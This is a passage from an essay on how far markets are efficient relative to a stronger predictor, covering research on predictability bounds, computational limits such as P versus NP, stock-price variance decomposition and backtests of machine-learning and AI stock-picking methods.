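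Economists' most familiar test would miss the pattern, because the correlation between returns in this market is zero at every time lag. A researcher who checked only those correlations would report a random walk, although a third of all returns are perfectly predictable. For any number of returns that a trader can remember, Hasanhodzic and colleagues describe a similar market that this trader cannot beat but a trader who remembers one more return can.

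Such a pattern may seem too contrived to matter, because in real markets a pattern that could make a good forecaster rich would often leave some trace that weaker traders could use. Suppose, for example, that a return always has the same sign as the majority of the three coin flips before it. A trader who remembers only the latest flip could predict the sign correctly 75% of the time.

But competition can hide the rest of this pattern from traders with that short memory. They would move the price in advance by half a unit in the direction they expected, after which their forecast would earn nothing. Three times in four, the price would then move another half unit in that direction, and one time in four it would move one and a half units the other way. These remaining moves average zero, so the market would be efficient relative to these traders. Yet someone who remembers all three flips could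 predict every remaining move, and those moves contain 75% of the original variance.

The strong trader in these examples unrealistically knows the pattern from the start, while a real trader has to find it in the data. Suppose that multiplying some of the last 30 returns together correctly predicts the direction of the next one 51% of the time, but nobody knows which ones to multiply. More than a billion combinations are possible, and picking out the right one would take about 100,000 observations, or roughly 400 years of daily prices. No forecaster could do it with far fewer unless it had some other reason to rule out most of the combinations. Greater intelligence would therefore help mainly by supplying such reasons, perhaps from an understanding of the companies involved.

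### How weak traders can create openings for strong ones

Trading usually shrinks the mispricing that prompted it, but it can also create new mispricings. Hasanhodzic and colleagues model the effect of trading by subtracting each bet from the return, so a correct bet shrinks the price move and a wrong bet enlarges it.

Suppose the returns repeat the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, and a trader remembers only the last two. This trader sees −1 followed by 1 three times in each cycle. The next return is −1 twice and 2 once, so the trader does best to bet on a fall each time, and is wrong only about the 2. After one round of trading, six of the seven returns have shrunk to zero, while the 2 has grown to 3. A trader who remembered five returns would have predicted the 2.

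In a more elaborate construction, a weak trader increases the number of bets that a strong trader can win. Each cycle has two halves, each with a large return of size 30 and a final return. Both traders can predict the direction of the large return in the first half, but only the strong trader can predict it in the second. The final returns follow opposite rules in the two halves. The strong trader's memory reaches back only as far as the large return, which is the same size in both halves, so the strong trader cannot tell which rule applies. It can therefore win only two bets per cycle, both on the large returns.

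If the weak trader goes first, its one winning bet cuts the large return from 30 to 29 in the first half only. The strong trader can now tell the halves apart and win four bets per cycle. If another strong trader goes first, it cuts the return to 29 in both halves, which still look alike, and the next strong trader can win only two bets per cycle. In this market, a strong trader does better after a weak trader than after another strong one, and better than if nobody else had traded.

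The proof shows that there can be markets where competition among weaker traders adds to what a better forecaster can find. This matters for the claim that competition leaves too little to find, but the proof does not show how common such markets are. The score also counts correct bets instead of money, and the traders take turns. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend the turn-taking on the grounds that users of some popular strategies update them only once a month, which leaves time for faster traders to respond.

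### Patterns that are hard for any computer to find

Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, connects market efficiency with an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

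For traders, too, checking is easier than finding. Checking whether a rule would have made money takes one pass through past prices, but there are vast numbers of rules to check. For a single share, Maymin finds a shortcut. The trader adds up the returns that followed each recent pattern of rises and falls, then buys only after the patterns with a positive total. This isn't enough when a rule must cover many shares on a fixed budget, because the trader then faces the knapsack problem, which is to choose items worth at least a certain amount without exceeding a limit on their total size. A polynomial-time method for every case of the knapsack problem would provide one for every problem in NP. Maymin argues that if P equals NP, traders can find all the profitable rules and trade on them until the profits disappear, but that otherwise they will miss some once the price history is long enough.

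Maymin also argues in the other direction, describing how an efficient market could solve logic puzzles. A trader would place orders in groups of three, such as "buy A, buy B or sell C", and the first order to go through would cancel the other two. If some way of filling the groups guaranteed a profit, traders in an efficient market ought to find it. Exchanges did not offer such orders across different securities when Maymin was writing. Maymin also assumes that traders would find the solution, which goes well beyond the usual definition of an efficient market.

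The argument therefore does not fully support the title. The difficulty of NP problems concerns their worst cases as they grow without limit, while a real trader has a limited number of shares to consider. With 1,000 possible purchases and a budget of $1 million in whole dollars, a standard method solves the knapsack problem exactly in about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Maymin responds to such practical shortcuts by arguing that even a few undiscovered rules would be enormously valuable, which is true but does not show that such rules exist.

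Maymin illustrates this with earlier results on momentum, the strategy of buying stocks that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. The strategy returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the main database of American share prices grew from 125,000 entries to about 1.75 million. He takes this as a sign that more data bring more undiscovered patterns. But three periods are too few to separate the effect of more data from that of everything else that changed.

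Maymin's argument would also limit a superhuman predictor. If P differs from NP, a machine has no polynomial-time method for finding every profitable rule either, and no one can profit from a rule that can't be found. The argument supports the view that markets will always contain some undiscovered patterns, but not the view that a better forecaster could find many of them.

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) divides market efficiency into four grades, according to the kind of computer that could profit. The least demanding grade requires only that finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, cannot profit. The most demanding requires that no general-purpose computer can profit, however much memory it has.

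The sequence made by writing the whole numbers one after another (123456789101112...) shows how far apart these grades can be. In the long run, every digit and every string of digits appears as often as it would by chance, so no finite-state machine can make money by betting on the next digit at fair odds. A general-purpose computer programmed with the rule can multiply its money by ten with every digit. Weinberger also proves that there are sequences on which no machine of an intermediate kind can make money, even though a general-purpose computer can predict every symbol.

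Weinberger criticizes Maymin for leaving out the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting to be matched. A trader makes a profit only by closing a position, so recognizing a good moment to buy is not enough. Weinberger proves that if orders can depend on whether earlier orders went through, deciding whether a given order will ever trade is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Brokers' software handles such orders, but most exchanges do not. Like Maymin's result, the proof concerns the worst cases, and ordinary orders may be much easier to predict.

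Weinberger concludes that no conceivable computer will be able to make full use of all available information, but that traders with the most computing power will presumably have an edge over the rest. This is a middle position in the dispute, because it accepts a limit on what any predictor could extract from prices but places that limit above what most traders reach today.

His own career provides an example of a market that was efficient relative to one firm but not to others. When he joined the bank HSBC in 1992, one trader worked full-time exploiting mismatches among three exchange rates, such as when changing dollars to yen and then to euros yields more euros than changing dollars to euros directly. Some months later, the bank moved the trader to other work because its systems had become too slow to profit regularly. Much faster systems can sometimes still profit from these mismatches.

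Weinberger's other example is the Medallion fund, which he reports returned an average of 39.9% a year after fees from 1989 to 2022, with only one year below 20%. Luck is a poor explanation for such a steady record, even though picking the most successful fund in hindsight tends to overstate skill. So for three decades, markets that most professional investors could not beat were inefficient relative to at least one firm. But people and their computers achieved this, so the record doesn't measure what a far better predictor could do.

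### Better forecasts and lasting wealth

A trader with superior forecasts will not necessarily end up with most of the money. Song and Jain (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?*, model a market of traditional investors and AI investors who predict the future more accurately. They find that, depending on the structure of the market, the AI investors may not beat the market in the long run and may even die out.

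This can happen in familiar ways. An investor who earns 10% a year and spends 8% will fall behind one who earns 5% and spends 1%. An accurate forecaster can also bet too much. Suppose a forecaster is right 60% of the time at even odds and stakes half its money on every bet. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so over many bets the money shrinks by about 3% per bet. Staking 20% each time would make it grow by about 2% per bet.

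These failures come from spending and bet size, and a predictor clever enough to beat the market would probably understand both. Song and Jain's result is a good reason not to assume that accuracy alone makes a trader rich, but it does not limit how much an accurate and careful trader could earn.

### The same record fits a gap of any size

All these models show that a market can be unprofitable for one class of traders and still profitable for a stronger class, but they don't establish how profitable. That depends on how reliable the pattern is, as a small change to the coin-flip market shows. Suppose the third return equals the product of the first two with probability q, and the negative of that product otherwise. The trader who remembers one return gains nothing, whatever q is. The trader who remembers two gains an average of 2q − 1 units from each group of three returns. This is one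 unit if q is 100%, but only 0.02 units if q is 51%, which trading costs might well exceed, and nothing if q is 50%.

The first trader's results look the same in every one of these markets, so even a century of them would contain no information about q. Human investors' results are more informative, because people differ in skill and their methods have improved over time. But by itself, the argument from relative efficiency proves only that a gap between human traders and a better predictor is possible. The size of that gap depends on facts about real prices, just as q can be measured only by someone who uses both earlier returns.

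## How much of future prices could be known in advance

A forecast of next month's share prices can fail because something unforeseeable happens or because the forecaster misjudges what was foreseeable. Investors' results mix the two kinds of failure, so we can't tell from them how much better a stronger predictor could do. Researchers have tried to separate the two with statistics. The predictable part of American share returns is, by one recent estimate, at least ten times what the best methods have captured.

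### The two parts of a forecast error

That estimate comes from Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. They write the return in the next period as

yₜ₊₁ = fₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here fₜ is the true expected return at time t, and εₜ₊₁ is the part that nobody can predict. A forecaster doesn't know f and has to use an estimate of it, f̂. The average squared error of the forecast is then

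E[(yₜ₊₁ − f̂ₜ)²] = E[(fₜ − f̂ₜ)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is *estimation error*, which comes from not knowing f. The second, σ², is irreducible uncertainty, the variance of ε. More data or a better method can reduce the first term but not the second.

Suppose the true chance of approval in the drug maker example is 80%. A trader who forecasts $50 will miss by $10 either way, so the average squared error is 100. Estimation error accounts for 36 of this, which is the square of the $6 gap between $50 and the correct forecast of $56. The other 64 is irreducible for anyone who must wait for the decision. An official who already knows the decision could avoid the whole error, so how much of it is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows.

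The highest R-squared that anyone could reach is the share of the variation that comes from f:

R* = 1 − σ²/Var(y)

This is 36% in the drug example. For real share prices, nobody can observe either f or σ², so R* has to be inferred.

### A lower bound from a failed forecast

Chen and colleagues infer how much of future returns could be predicted by calculating how much error a method must make by mistaking noise for a pattern. Suppose a forecaster predicts that next month's return will equal the average of the last 12 monthly returns. Each of those returns contains noise with variance σ², so their average contains noise with variance σ²/12, which adds to the forecast's error. They call the multiplier on σ² the limits-to-learning gap, L, which here is 1/12. For a method that gives unequal weights to past returns, L is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the months in the test.

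The method may also miss some of the true pattern, so its squared error is at least (1 + L)σ². Dividing by the variance of returns gives 1 − R ≥ (1 + L)(1 − R*), where R is the R-squared that the method achieved out of sample. Rearranged, this is

R* ≥ (R + L)/(1 + L)

Suppose a method with L = 0.30 scores R = −0.05, which is worse than a constant forecast of zero. If returns were pure noise, a method with this L should have scored about −0.30. Some of what it learned must therefore have been real, though most researchers would conclude from the negative score that it had found nothing. The formula gives (−0.05 + 0.30)/1.30, or about 0.19, so at least 19% of the variation is predictable in principle.

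The bound is useful only for methods that overfit heavily. A regression with two coefficients and 720 months of data has an L of about 0.003, so its bound is almost the same as its measured R-squared.

### The estimate for American shares

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to a standard set of monthly series on American shares, bonds and inflation. They trained their method on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested it on data from 1990 to 2024. They built as many as 20,000 random nonlinear combinations of the original series, far more than the 684 months of training data. They forecast each series with ridge regression, which limits overfitting by shrinking its coefficients towards zero. They kept the shrinkage weak so that L would be large.

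The method's forecasts of market returns were worse than useless, with a negative R-squared. But after the correction for L, the implied lower bound on R* was about 20% a month. Chen and colleagues compare this with the 1–2% that the best machine-learning methods have achieved. Others had reached a similar level long before. For example, *Forecasting Stock Market Returns* (Ferreira and Santa-Clara, 2008) reported nearly 1.6% from forecasting dividend yields, earnings growth and changes in the price-earnings ratio separately.

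The 20% figure depends on which curve the method uses to make nonlinear combinations. After allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, the bound is 19% with a curve that replaces negative values with zero and 9% with one that flattens extreme values. An updated presentation, Chen, Kelly and Malamud's *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2026), gives 20% and 6%.

Some checks support the method. In simulations where Chen and colleagues knew the true predictability, the bound stayed below it after the allowance for sampling error. They also compared the bounds for 14 real series with their best forecasts of each. For the interest rate on Treasury bills, the bound and the result of their best method were both 10%. Across all 14 series, the bounds from the flattening curve correlated at 0.80 with the results of their best nonlinear method. Market returns are one of the exceptions, because no method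 has come near the bound.

### What an R-squared of 20% would be worth

Even small improvements in R-squared can be valuable to an investor who buys more shares when the forecast is good and fewer when it is bad. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, work out how much such an investor gains. If S is the Sharpe ratio from simply holding the market and R is the R-squared of the forecast, both measured monthly, the square of the new Sharpe ratio is

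(S² + R)/(1 − R)

Suppose holding the market gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Dividing by √12 gives a monthly ratio of 0.144, whose square is 0.0208. With an R-squared of 1%, the formula gives a squared monthly ratio of 0.0308/0.99, or 0.0311. Taking the square root and multiplying by √12 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.61. The table shows the results for larger values, including the lower of the two December 2025 bounds. The third column is for an investor who keeps average volatility at 15% a year, and the last is for normally distributed returns.

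| Monthly R-squared | Annual Sharpe ratio | Annual gain above the safe rate | Months correctly called above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.61 | 9% | 53% |
| 9% | 1.2 | 18% | 60% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 27% | 65% |

These figures exclude trading costs and apply to an investor who can borrow and sell short freely. They also cover only one decision a month about one asset, the market as a whole. Similar forecasts for many assets would raise the Sharpe ratio further.

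Campbell and Thompson warn that regressions with a large R-squared "would be too profitable to believe" and advise investors to suspect that such results are spurious. This is a good reason to distrust a researcher who reports an R-squared of 20%, since rivals with similar tools would probably have found the pattern and traded it away. It is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues, who think the pattern is too hard for anyone to learn from the available data, because a pattern that nobody can trade on can last indefinitely.

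An R-squared of 20% would also be hard to explain as a changing reward for risk. If shares return 7.5% a year more than the safe asset on average, with a volatility of 15%, then in about 37% of months a forecaster with that R-squared would expect shares to return less than the safe asset. Investors who understood this would not willingly hold shares in those months. If the 20% estimate is right, most of the predictable part of returns is probably mispricing.

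### Doubts about the estimate

Two of the three researchers have ties to AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that could benefit if clients believed that complex models had much left to find. Bryan Kelly works for the firm, and Semyon Malamud is a consultant to it. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily AQR's, and the researchers have published their code.

The mathematics assumes that ε is independent from month to month, independent of the predictors, and equally variable throughout, but real returns vary much more in some decades than in others. Chen and colleagues therefore divide each series by its recent volatility, cut off values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and remove the part of each month's value that the previous month's value predicts.

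Bryzgalova (2026) makes the most direct criticism in a discussion of *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, pointing out that the numerator, R + L, is a small difference between two large numbers. In this application, L is typically between 1 and 3, while R is between −0.8 and −2.5. If L is 2, the bound is 10% when R is −1.70 but 6.7% when R is −1.80. Small choices in preparing the data can therefore change the bound by a third or more. For stock market volatility, one curve gives a bound of 17% and the other gives zero.

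This sensitivity makes the assumption of constant noise important. Suppose returns are completely unpredictable, L is 2, and the noise has 10% less variance in the training years than in the test years. The method would absorb less noise than the formula allows for and would score −1.8 instead of −2, so the bound would be 6.7% even though the true value is zero. A difference of 30% would produce a bound of 20%. Rescaling by recent volatility should remove most of such a difference. The bound also held when Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated returns with changing volatility, but the simulated volatility had the same long-run average throughout.

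They also report the highest bound they found over different numbers of nonlinear combinations, and the 95% guarantee on each bound doesn't extend to the highest of several. On the other hand, cutting off extreme values may make the bound too low. By Bryzgalova's count, the cutoff affects 25 months of returns, including October 1987 and four months of 2008, and earlier studies found returns to be much more predictable in recessions than at other times. Bryzgalova accepts that true predictability is at least as high as the bound and asks for more evidence on how stable the bound is. There is therefore a reasonable case that market returns are more predictable than existing methods suggest, but 20% is a fragile estimate of how much more.

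Other economists have criticized an earlier paper in the same line of work, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). In it, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that models with more parameters than observations predict market returns better than simple ones. One version seemed to time the market well even though it used 12,000 nonlinear combinations of 15 predictors and only 12 months of training data.

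Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found a simpler explanation. With so many combinations and so few months, the forecast is just a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, with the most weight on months whose predictors most resemble today's. Predictors such as the ratio of dividends to prices change slowly, so these are nearly always the most recent months. The method therefore buys after the market has risen and bets more when the predictors have been calm. This strategy happened to work well in the historical data.

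To check whether the method had learned this from the data, Nagel altered the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The method still bought after rises and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictors' information about future returns but kept their slow movement and changes in volatility, and the method performed almost as well as before.

Nagel's result shows that a complex method can make money in a historical test without having learned anything about what moves returns. It does not refute the lower bound, which Chen and colleagues calculated from 57 years of training data instead of one year. But Nagel doubts that even several decades of data are enough to learn a complicated relationship between predictors and returns.

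### Whether data or intelligence is the bottleneck

Suppose 20% of the variation in market returns is predictable. Whether a superhuman predictor could capture it depends on why existing methods capture so little of it.

One of Chen and colleagues' results supports the view that no forecaster could do better than existing methods with the same data. They consider a setting in which returns depend on many signals, and each signal's effect is an independent random draw with an average of zero. They prove that no method can then do better on average, given the same data, than ridge regression with the right amount of shrinkage. A superhuman predictor in this setting would run the same ridge regression as everyone else, because more intelligence could not make up for the shortage of data.

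A shortage of data can severely limit how much of future returns even the best possible method could predict. Suppose 2,000 independent signals together explain 20% of the variation in monthly returns. With 1,000 months of data, the best possible method would predict about 1.8% of that variation, which is close to what real methods achieve. Reaching 10% would take about 9,000 months, or 750 years, of data, and the signals' effects would have to stay the same throughout.

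A similar limit applies to choosing individual shares. In *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, Da, Nagel and Xiu study traders who learn from past data which assets have alpha. If alphas are small and rare, even traders who use the best possible machine learning cannot exploit all the mispricings, and their Sharpe ratio is far below what it would be if they knew every alpha. Mispricings can therefore survive competition among traders who analyse the data without mistakes.

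But these results limit a forecaster only if it has to learn the effects from the price record. Knowledge from other sources can replace centuries of price data. In the ridge regression setting, the forecaster starts without knowing which signals matter or in which direction. If only 20 of the 2,000 signals had any effect, and the forecaster knew which 20 from an understanding of the economy, the same 1,000 months of data would give an R-squared of more than 18%.

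Campbell and Thompson provide evidence of this on a small scale. In the early 1930s, shares were very cheap relative to company earnings, which in theory predicts high returns. But a regression on the data available at the time gave the relationship the wrong sign and forecast that shares would do worse than the safe asset. Campbell and Thompson corrected such errors by ruling out relationships and forecasts that made no economic sense, which almost always improved the forecasts.

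They then took the size of the relationship from a simple formula for valuing a steadily growing company, instead of estimating it from past returns. Depending on the measure of value, their monthly out-of-sample R-squared ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% with ordinary regressions and from 0.24% to 0.97% with the formula. The formula is only roughly true, but it can still be better than an estimate from too little data.

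These gains are far below the 20% estimated for the whole market, and nobody knows how much better theory could improve predictions. It could probably help more with single companies than with the market as a whole. A forecaster who understands pharmacology can judge the drug maker's chance of approval from the trial results, without a long history of the company's share price. It is less clear what similar knowledge would help predict next month's return on the whole market, which depends on millions of decisions by people who are also trying to predict it.

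A superhuman predictor could also use much more data than the few monthly series that Chen and colleagues studied, including company accounts, news reports and market records from other countries. This data would give the predictor more evidence about patterns that many companies share, but it would still have only one Great Depression to learn from.

### Patterns that only hindsight reveals

Returns could be predictable in principle even if investors had not been careless. In Franzoni's example, investors who had only a short record of data underpriced profitable companies, and only later data revealed the error. *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (Martin and Nagel, 2022) shows how strong such patterns can be even when investors learn from the evidence as well as anyone could.

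Dividends in the model depend on many company traits, and investors have to learn the effect of each trait from past data. The investors care only about average returns, so the joint-hypothesis problem does not arise, and they have correct beliefs about how large the effects are likely to be. But there are almost as many traits as companies, so the investors' estimates remain imprecise. A researcher who tests the market with the full record will almost certainly reject efficiency. If the researcher instead predicts later returns using only the data available at each date, trading on those predictions earns nothing on average.

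Martin and Nagel found a similar contrast in real data. They used the previous 120 months of each American share's returns to predict its next return. A regression over the full five decades picked up several well-known patterns, including momentum. When they made each forecast using only the preceding 20 years of data, the patterns were much weaker, and in recent years they had almost no predictive power. Some patterns did predict returns in the earlier decades, and Martin and Nagel suggest that investors at the time were less able to process price histories. This would fit the view that markets are efficient relative to the tools investors have at the time.

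The same distinction applies to the 20% estimate, which is a bound on what somebody who already knew the true relationship could predict. Investors may have had no way to learn that relationship. Chen and colleagues accept this, and show that investors who learn rationally from too little data will react to noise, so prices move more than the companies' prospects justify. Such prices would be wrong, but nobody with the same data and the same starting beliefs could profit from the errors.

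A superhuman predictor could beat Martin and Nagel's investors only with more information, because those investors start with correct beliefs and make no errors in reasoning. Real investors may not meet that standard. When Martin and Nagel also simulated investors who ignored too many of the signals or gave them too little weight, returns became predictable out of sample, so a better reasoner could profit from the same data.

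### News and noise in daily prices

Another way to look for predictable movement is to ask how much of each day's price change lasts. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, studied the daily returns of all common shares on the main American exchanges from 1960 to 2015. They divided the variance of returns into four parts:

| Source of price movement | Share of daily variance |
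|---|---|
| Public news about the company | 37% |
| Temporary mispricing ("noise") | 31% |
| Private information revealed by trading | 24% |
| News about the whole market | 8% |

The method follows each surprise until the price settles. Suppose a burst of buying raises a share's price by 0.90%, but half of that rise disappears over the next two weeks. Brogaard and colleagues count the lasting 0.45% as information, which they call private because it reached the price through trading, and the other 0.45% as noise. They count lasting changes that come from neither trading nor the whole market as public news about the company.

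Brogaard and colleagues use "noise" to mean temporary price changes, which must reverse. A trader who could recognize them would know which way the price was likely to move next. Noise in this sense is almost the opposite of ε, the noise in Chen and colleagues' equation, which is unpredictable by definition.

Only part of the 31% of daily price variance that is noise could be predicted, because the noise includes new pricing errors as well as the correction of old ones. If each day's error disappeared by the next day, half of the noise would be corrections, and a trader who knew every error exactly could predict about 15% of daily variance. If half of each error remained the next day, the figure would be about 8%. Even that would give an annual Sharpe ratio of more than 4 on a single share, before trading costs.

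Trading costs would take much of the profit from predicting this noise. Some of the noise comes from the mechanics of trading, such as the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, and a trader has to pay that gap to exploit the noise. Noise is also a smaller part of price movements in the stocks of large companies, where a rich trader would most want to trade, and it has declined sharply since the mid-1990s. These findings suggest that competition has already removed many short-lived pricing errors.

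The division also depends on what the model can measure. Brogaard and colleagues treat whatever remains of a price change after 15 trading days as permanent, so if a mispricing took years to disappear, they would count most of it as information. They attribute to public news whatever is left after measuring the other categories, and did not match price changes to actual announcements.

Studies that look for the news itself attribute less of the movement in prices to it. *Information, Trading, and Volatility* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) used software to identify important company news in published text. The news explained 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. Cutler, Poterba and Summers, in an earlier paper also called *What Moves Stock Prices?*, found it hard to explain more than a third of the variance of the whole market with economic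 news, even in hindsight. They often could not identify any major news on days when the market moved sharply.

Price changes without visible news may come from private information, investors' changing moods, or large funds' need to buy and sell. A predictor that understood these traders well might foresee some of the changes, but a good forecast of the news would not be enough, as experiments with advance news also suggest.

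News that surprises the market doesn't have to surprise everyone. Brogaard and colleagues' method would count the drug maker's price jump from $50 to $60 as public news, although the trial results had already put the chance of approval at 80%. The 69% of daily price movement that they attribute to information therefore includes both events that nobody could have foreseen and events that the market could have foreseen but didn't, and their method cannot separate the two.

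## What happens when later methods are tried on earlier markets

Researchers can test later methods on data from earlier markets. They take years in which most professionals failed to beat the market, give one simulated trader a technique that its rivals lacked, and calculate what it would have earned. A large profit from public information would mean that the market was inefficient relative to a trader who could make better use of that information. This is the closest available test of whether the evidence for efficiency applies to a superhuman predictor, though none of the methods tried so far comes near that level.

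A fair test applies a later method using only information available at the time, and deducts the trading costs of the period. Until 1997, American exchanges priced most shares in eighths of a dollar, so buying a $20 share from a dealer and selling it back cost at least 0.6%. Even a careful test will overstate profits, because simulated orders don't move prices or alert rivals.

### An AI analyst for 3,300 funds

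The best-known test of this kind is by Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, researchers at Stanford and Boston College. They built an "AI analyst" to find out how much American fund managers could have gained from public data (Walsh 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). They first had it look for links between 170 variables and later returns in data from 1980 to 1990. The variables ranged from simple ones, such as Treasury rates and credit ratings, to measures of the tone of companies' filings and calls with investors.

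The program was a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company is small and whether trading in its shares has risen. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the program's forecast is the average of the trees' forecasts.

The AI analyst then adjusted the real portfolios of about 3,300 actively managed funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020, starting each time from the manager's real portfolio. It sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance, replaced those with poor prospects with similar shares that had better prospects, and moved money from the very worst into an index fund. In a typical quarter it changed about half of the holdings but kept each fund's risk level and number of shares the same.

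The managers' own alpha averaged $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it beat 93% of the managers over the lifetimes of their funds. McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager*, reports that the average fund charged $3.6 million a quarter in fees. If those fees were about 1% of assets a year, the average fund held about $1.4 billion and the AI analyst added nearly 5% a year. By Fama and French's estimate of how much skill varies between funds, that would put the AI analyst almost four standard deviations above the average manager.

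Trading costs would probably not have eliminated the gain. Replacing half of a $1.4 billion portfolio means selling $700 million of shares and buying another $700 million. At the minimum trading cost for a $20 share in the early 1990s, this would have cost about $4.5 million a quarter. Dealers' margins alone would therefore not have eliminated the $17.1 million gain, even if that figure leaves out every trading cost. The effect of such large orders on prices is a more serious problem, especially in small companies, and could have cost much more.

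The forecasts seem free of the most obvious kind of look-ahead bias. CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) reports that the researchers retrained the model every year on a growing window of data, so it did not learn from future returns. But they chose the 170 variables in the 2020s, after decades of published research into which company traits predict returns. They also chose a method already known to work well on this sort of data.

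The managers could have read about the technique for most of the test period, since Tin Kam Ho proposed random decision forests in 1995 and Leo Breiman gave them their standard form in 2001. Computing power would have limited its use in the early years. Walsh notes that any investment firm could have done the same work earlier by hiring enough quantitative analysts, but the expense put firms off.

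The AI analyst's advantage therefore lay in combining simple variables consistently and with little effort, and owed little to superior insight. It relied mostly on variables such as company size and the value of shares traded. Some of the improvement came from avoiding bad shares rather than finding good ones. McKenna reports that when the researchers let it choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds.

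The program also had no rivals using the same method, and both deHaan and Noh expect much of the advantage to disappear if everyone adopts it, so the result is a poor guide to what such a program would earn today. This matters less for a superhuman predictor, which would also be ahead of its rivals at first. A random forest is a small step beyond human analysts, since it can't follow an argument in a company report or judge whether a new product will sell. If the result holds up, that small step was still worth several times the managers' own alpha.

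### Searching old prices for trading rules

Later methods do not always find a way to beat earlier markets. In 1999 Franklin Allen and Risto Karjalainen published a test of trading rules for the S&P 500 index, using daily prices from 1928 to 1995. They found the rules with a genetic algorithm, a technique from the 1970s that imitates natural selection. The computer starts with random rules, keeps those that would have made the most money, combines parts of them and repeats this many times.

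The rules did not consistently earn more than holding the index, after trading costs, in the years that Allen and Karjalainen had kept out of the search. The rules had some ability to hold shares when returns were high and volatility was low. Allen and Karjalainen traced most of this ability to a slight tendency for one day's return to resemble the previous day's, which was too weak to cover trading costs.

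This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently modern method would have profited easily in an older market. The technique came decades after the early part of the data, and the computers came later still. However, the program's only input was the past prices of one index. As the ridge regression example showed, a forecaster with little data and no other knowledge may be unable to learn a real pattern, however good its method.

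Brogaard and Zareei (2022), in *Machine Learning and the Stock Market*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They tried a range of machine-learning algorithms on past prices and found trading rules that were profitable out of sample. A genetic algorithm had an advantage over methods that try to minimise forecasting errors, because it could keep a rule that was often wrong as long as the rule made money overall.

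The profits fell over time, which Brogaard and Zareei take as a sign that markets have become more efficient. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* gives other examples of the same decline. One is pairs trading, in which a trader finds two shares whose prices usually move together and, when the prices diverge, buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one short. A group at Morgan Stanley used it in the 1980s, long before academics made it popular in 2006. In historical tests, pairs trading, strategies based on published company traits, and brute-force searches of company data all do much worse after the early 2000s.

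By then computers and financial data had become cheap enough for many firms to run such searches. The timing fits the view that a market is efficient relative to the tools its traders have. A method made money while few people could use it, and much less once many could. But trading also became cheaper in those years, which would have let firms profit from smaller patterns, so better forecasting may not be the whole explanation.

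### Knowing which variables will matter

The AI analyst's designers knew which company traits had interested later researchers. *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much difference such knowledge can make. Most earlier tests of machine learning had applied predictors from academic journals even to years before anyone had discovered those predictors. For example, rapid growth in a company's assets became known as a sign of poor future returns only in the 2000s, so an investor in 1987 would have had no reason to single it out.

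To avoid this, Li and colleagues systematically combined items in company accounts to produce more than 18,000 signals, good and bad. Their program had to learn from past data which signals were useful. It used boosted regression trees, which are decision trees built one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They tested the program on data from 1987 to 2019 by buying the shares with the highest forecasts and selling short those with the lowest.

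With equal amounts in each share, this earned 0.95% a month, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.02. A well-known earlier study that used neural networks and published predictors had reported 3.27% a month and a Sharpe ratio of 2.45. When Li and colleagues gave their own program a large set of published predictors, it earned 5.18% a month, so a weaker algorithm does not explain the lower return.

The 0.95% is the fairer measure of what an investor with this program could have earned at the time, and trading costs reduce it to 0.73% a month. But the strategy worked mainly in small companies. When it held shares in proportion to company size, its return fell to 0.40% a month before costs and 0.25% after them. A second version, which used only the previous 120 months of returns, as Martin and Nagel had done, earned 1.38% a month before costs and lost 0.97% a month after them.

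The 5.18% also suggests what a trader might have earned by knowing in 1987 which variables to look at. A superhuman predictor might have worked out some of them by reasoning about how companies and investors behave, but no predictor could have worked out all of them, because some published patterns are partly luck. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found in a 2016 study that the returns from trading on 97 published variables were 26% lower in the years just after the original data ended, before publication could have had its full effect. Luck could explain at most about that much of the original return, so most of it was probably real. The published variables also draw on a wider range of facts than company accounts, so better reasoning alone would not have closed the whole gap.

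*Machine Learning in Investing* (Swedroe 2026) describes a study by Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz that separates the value of more data from that of a more sophisticated method. They compared models using 6 predictors with models using 94, and simple linear models with neural networks, which can capture more complicated relationships. In a conventional academic test, the extra predictors and the complicated relationships each added about 1% a month.

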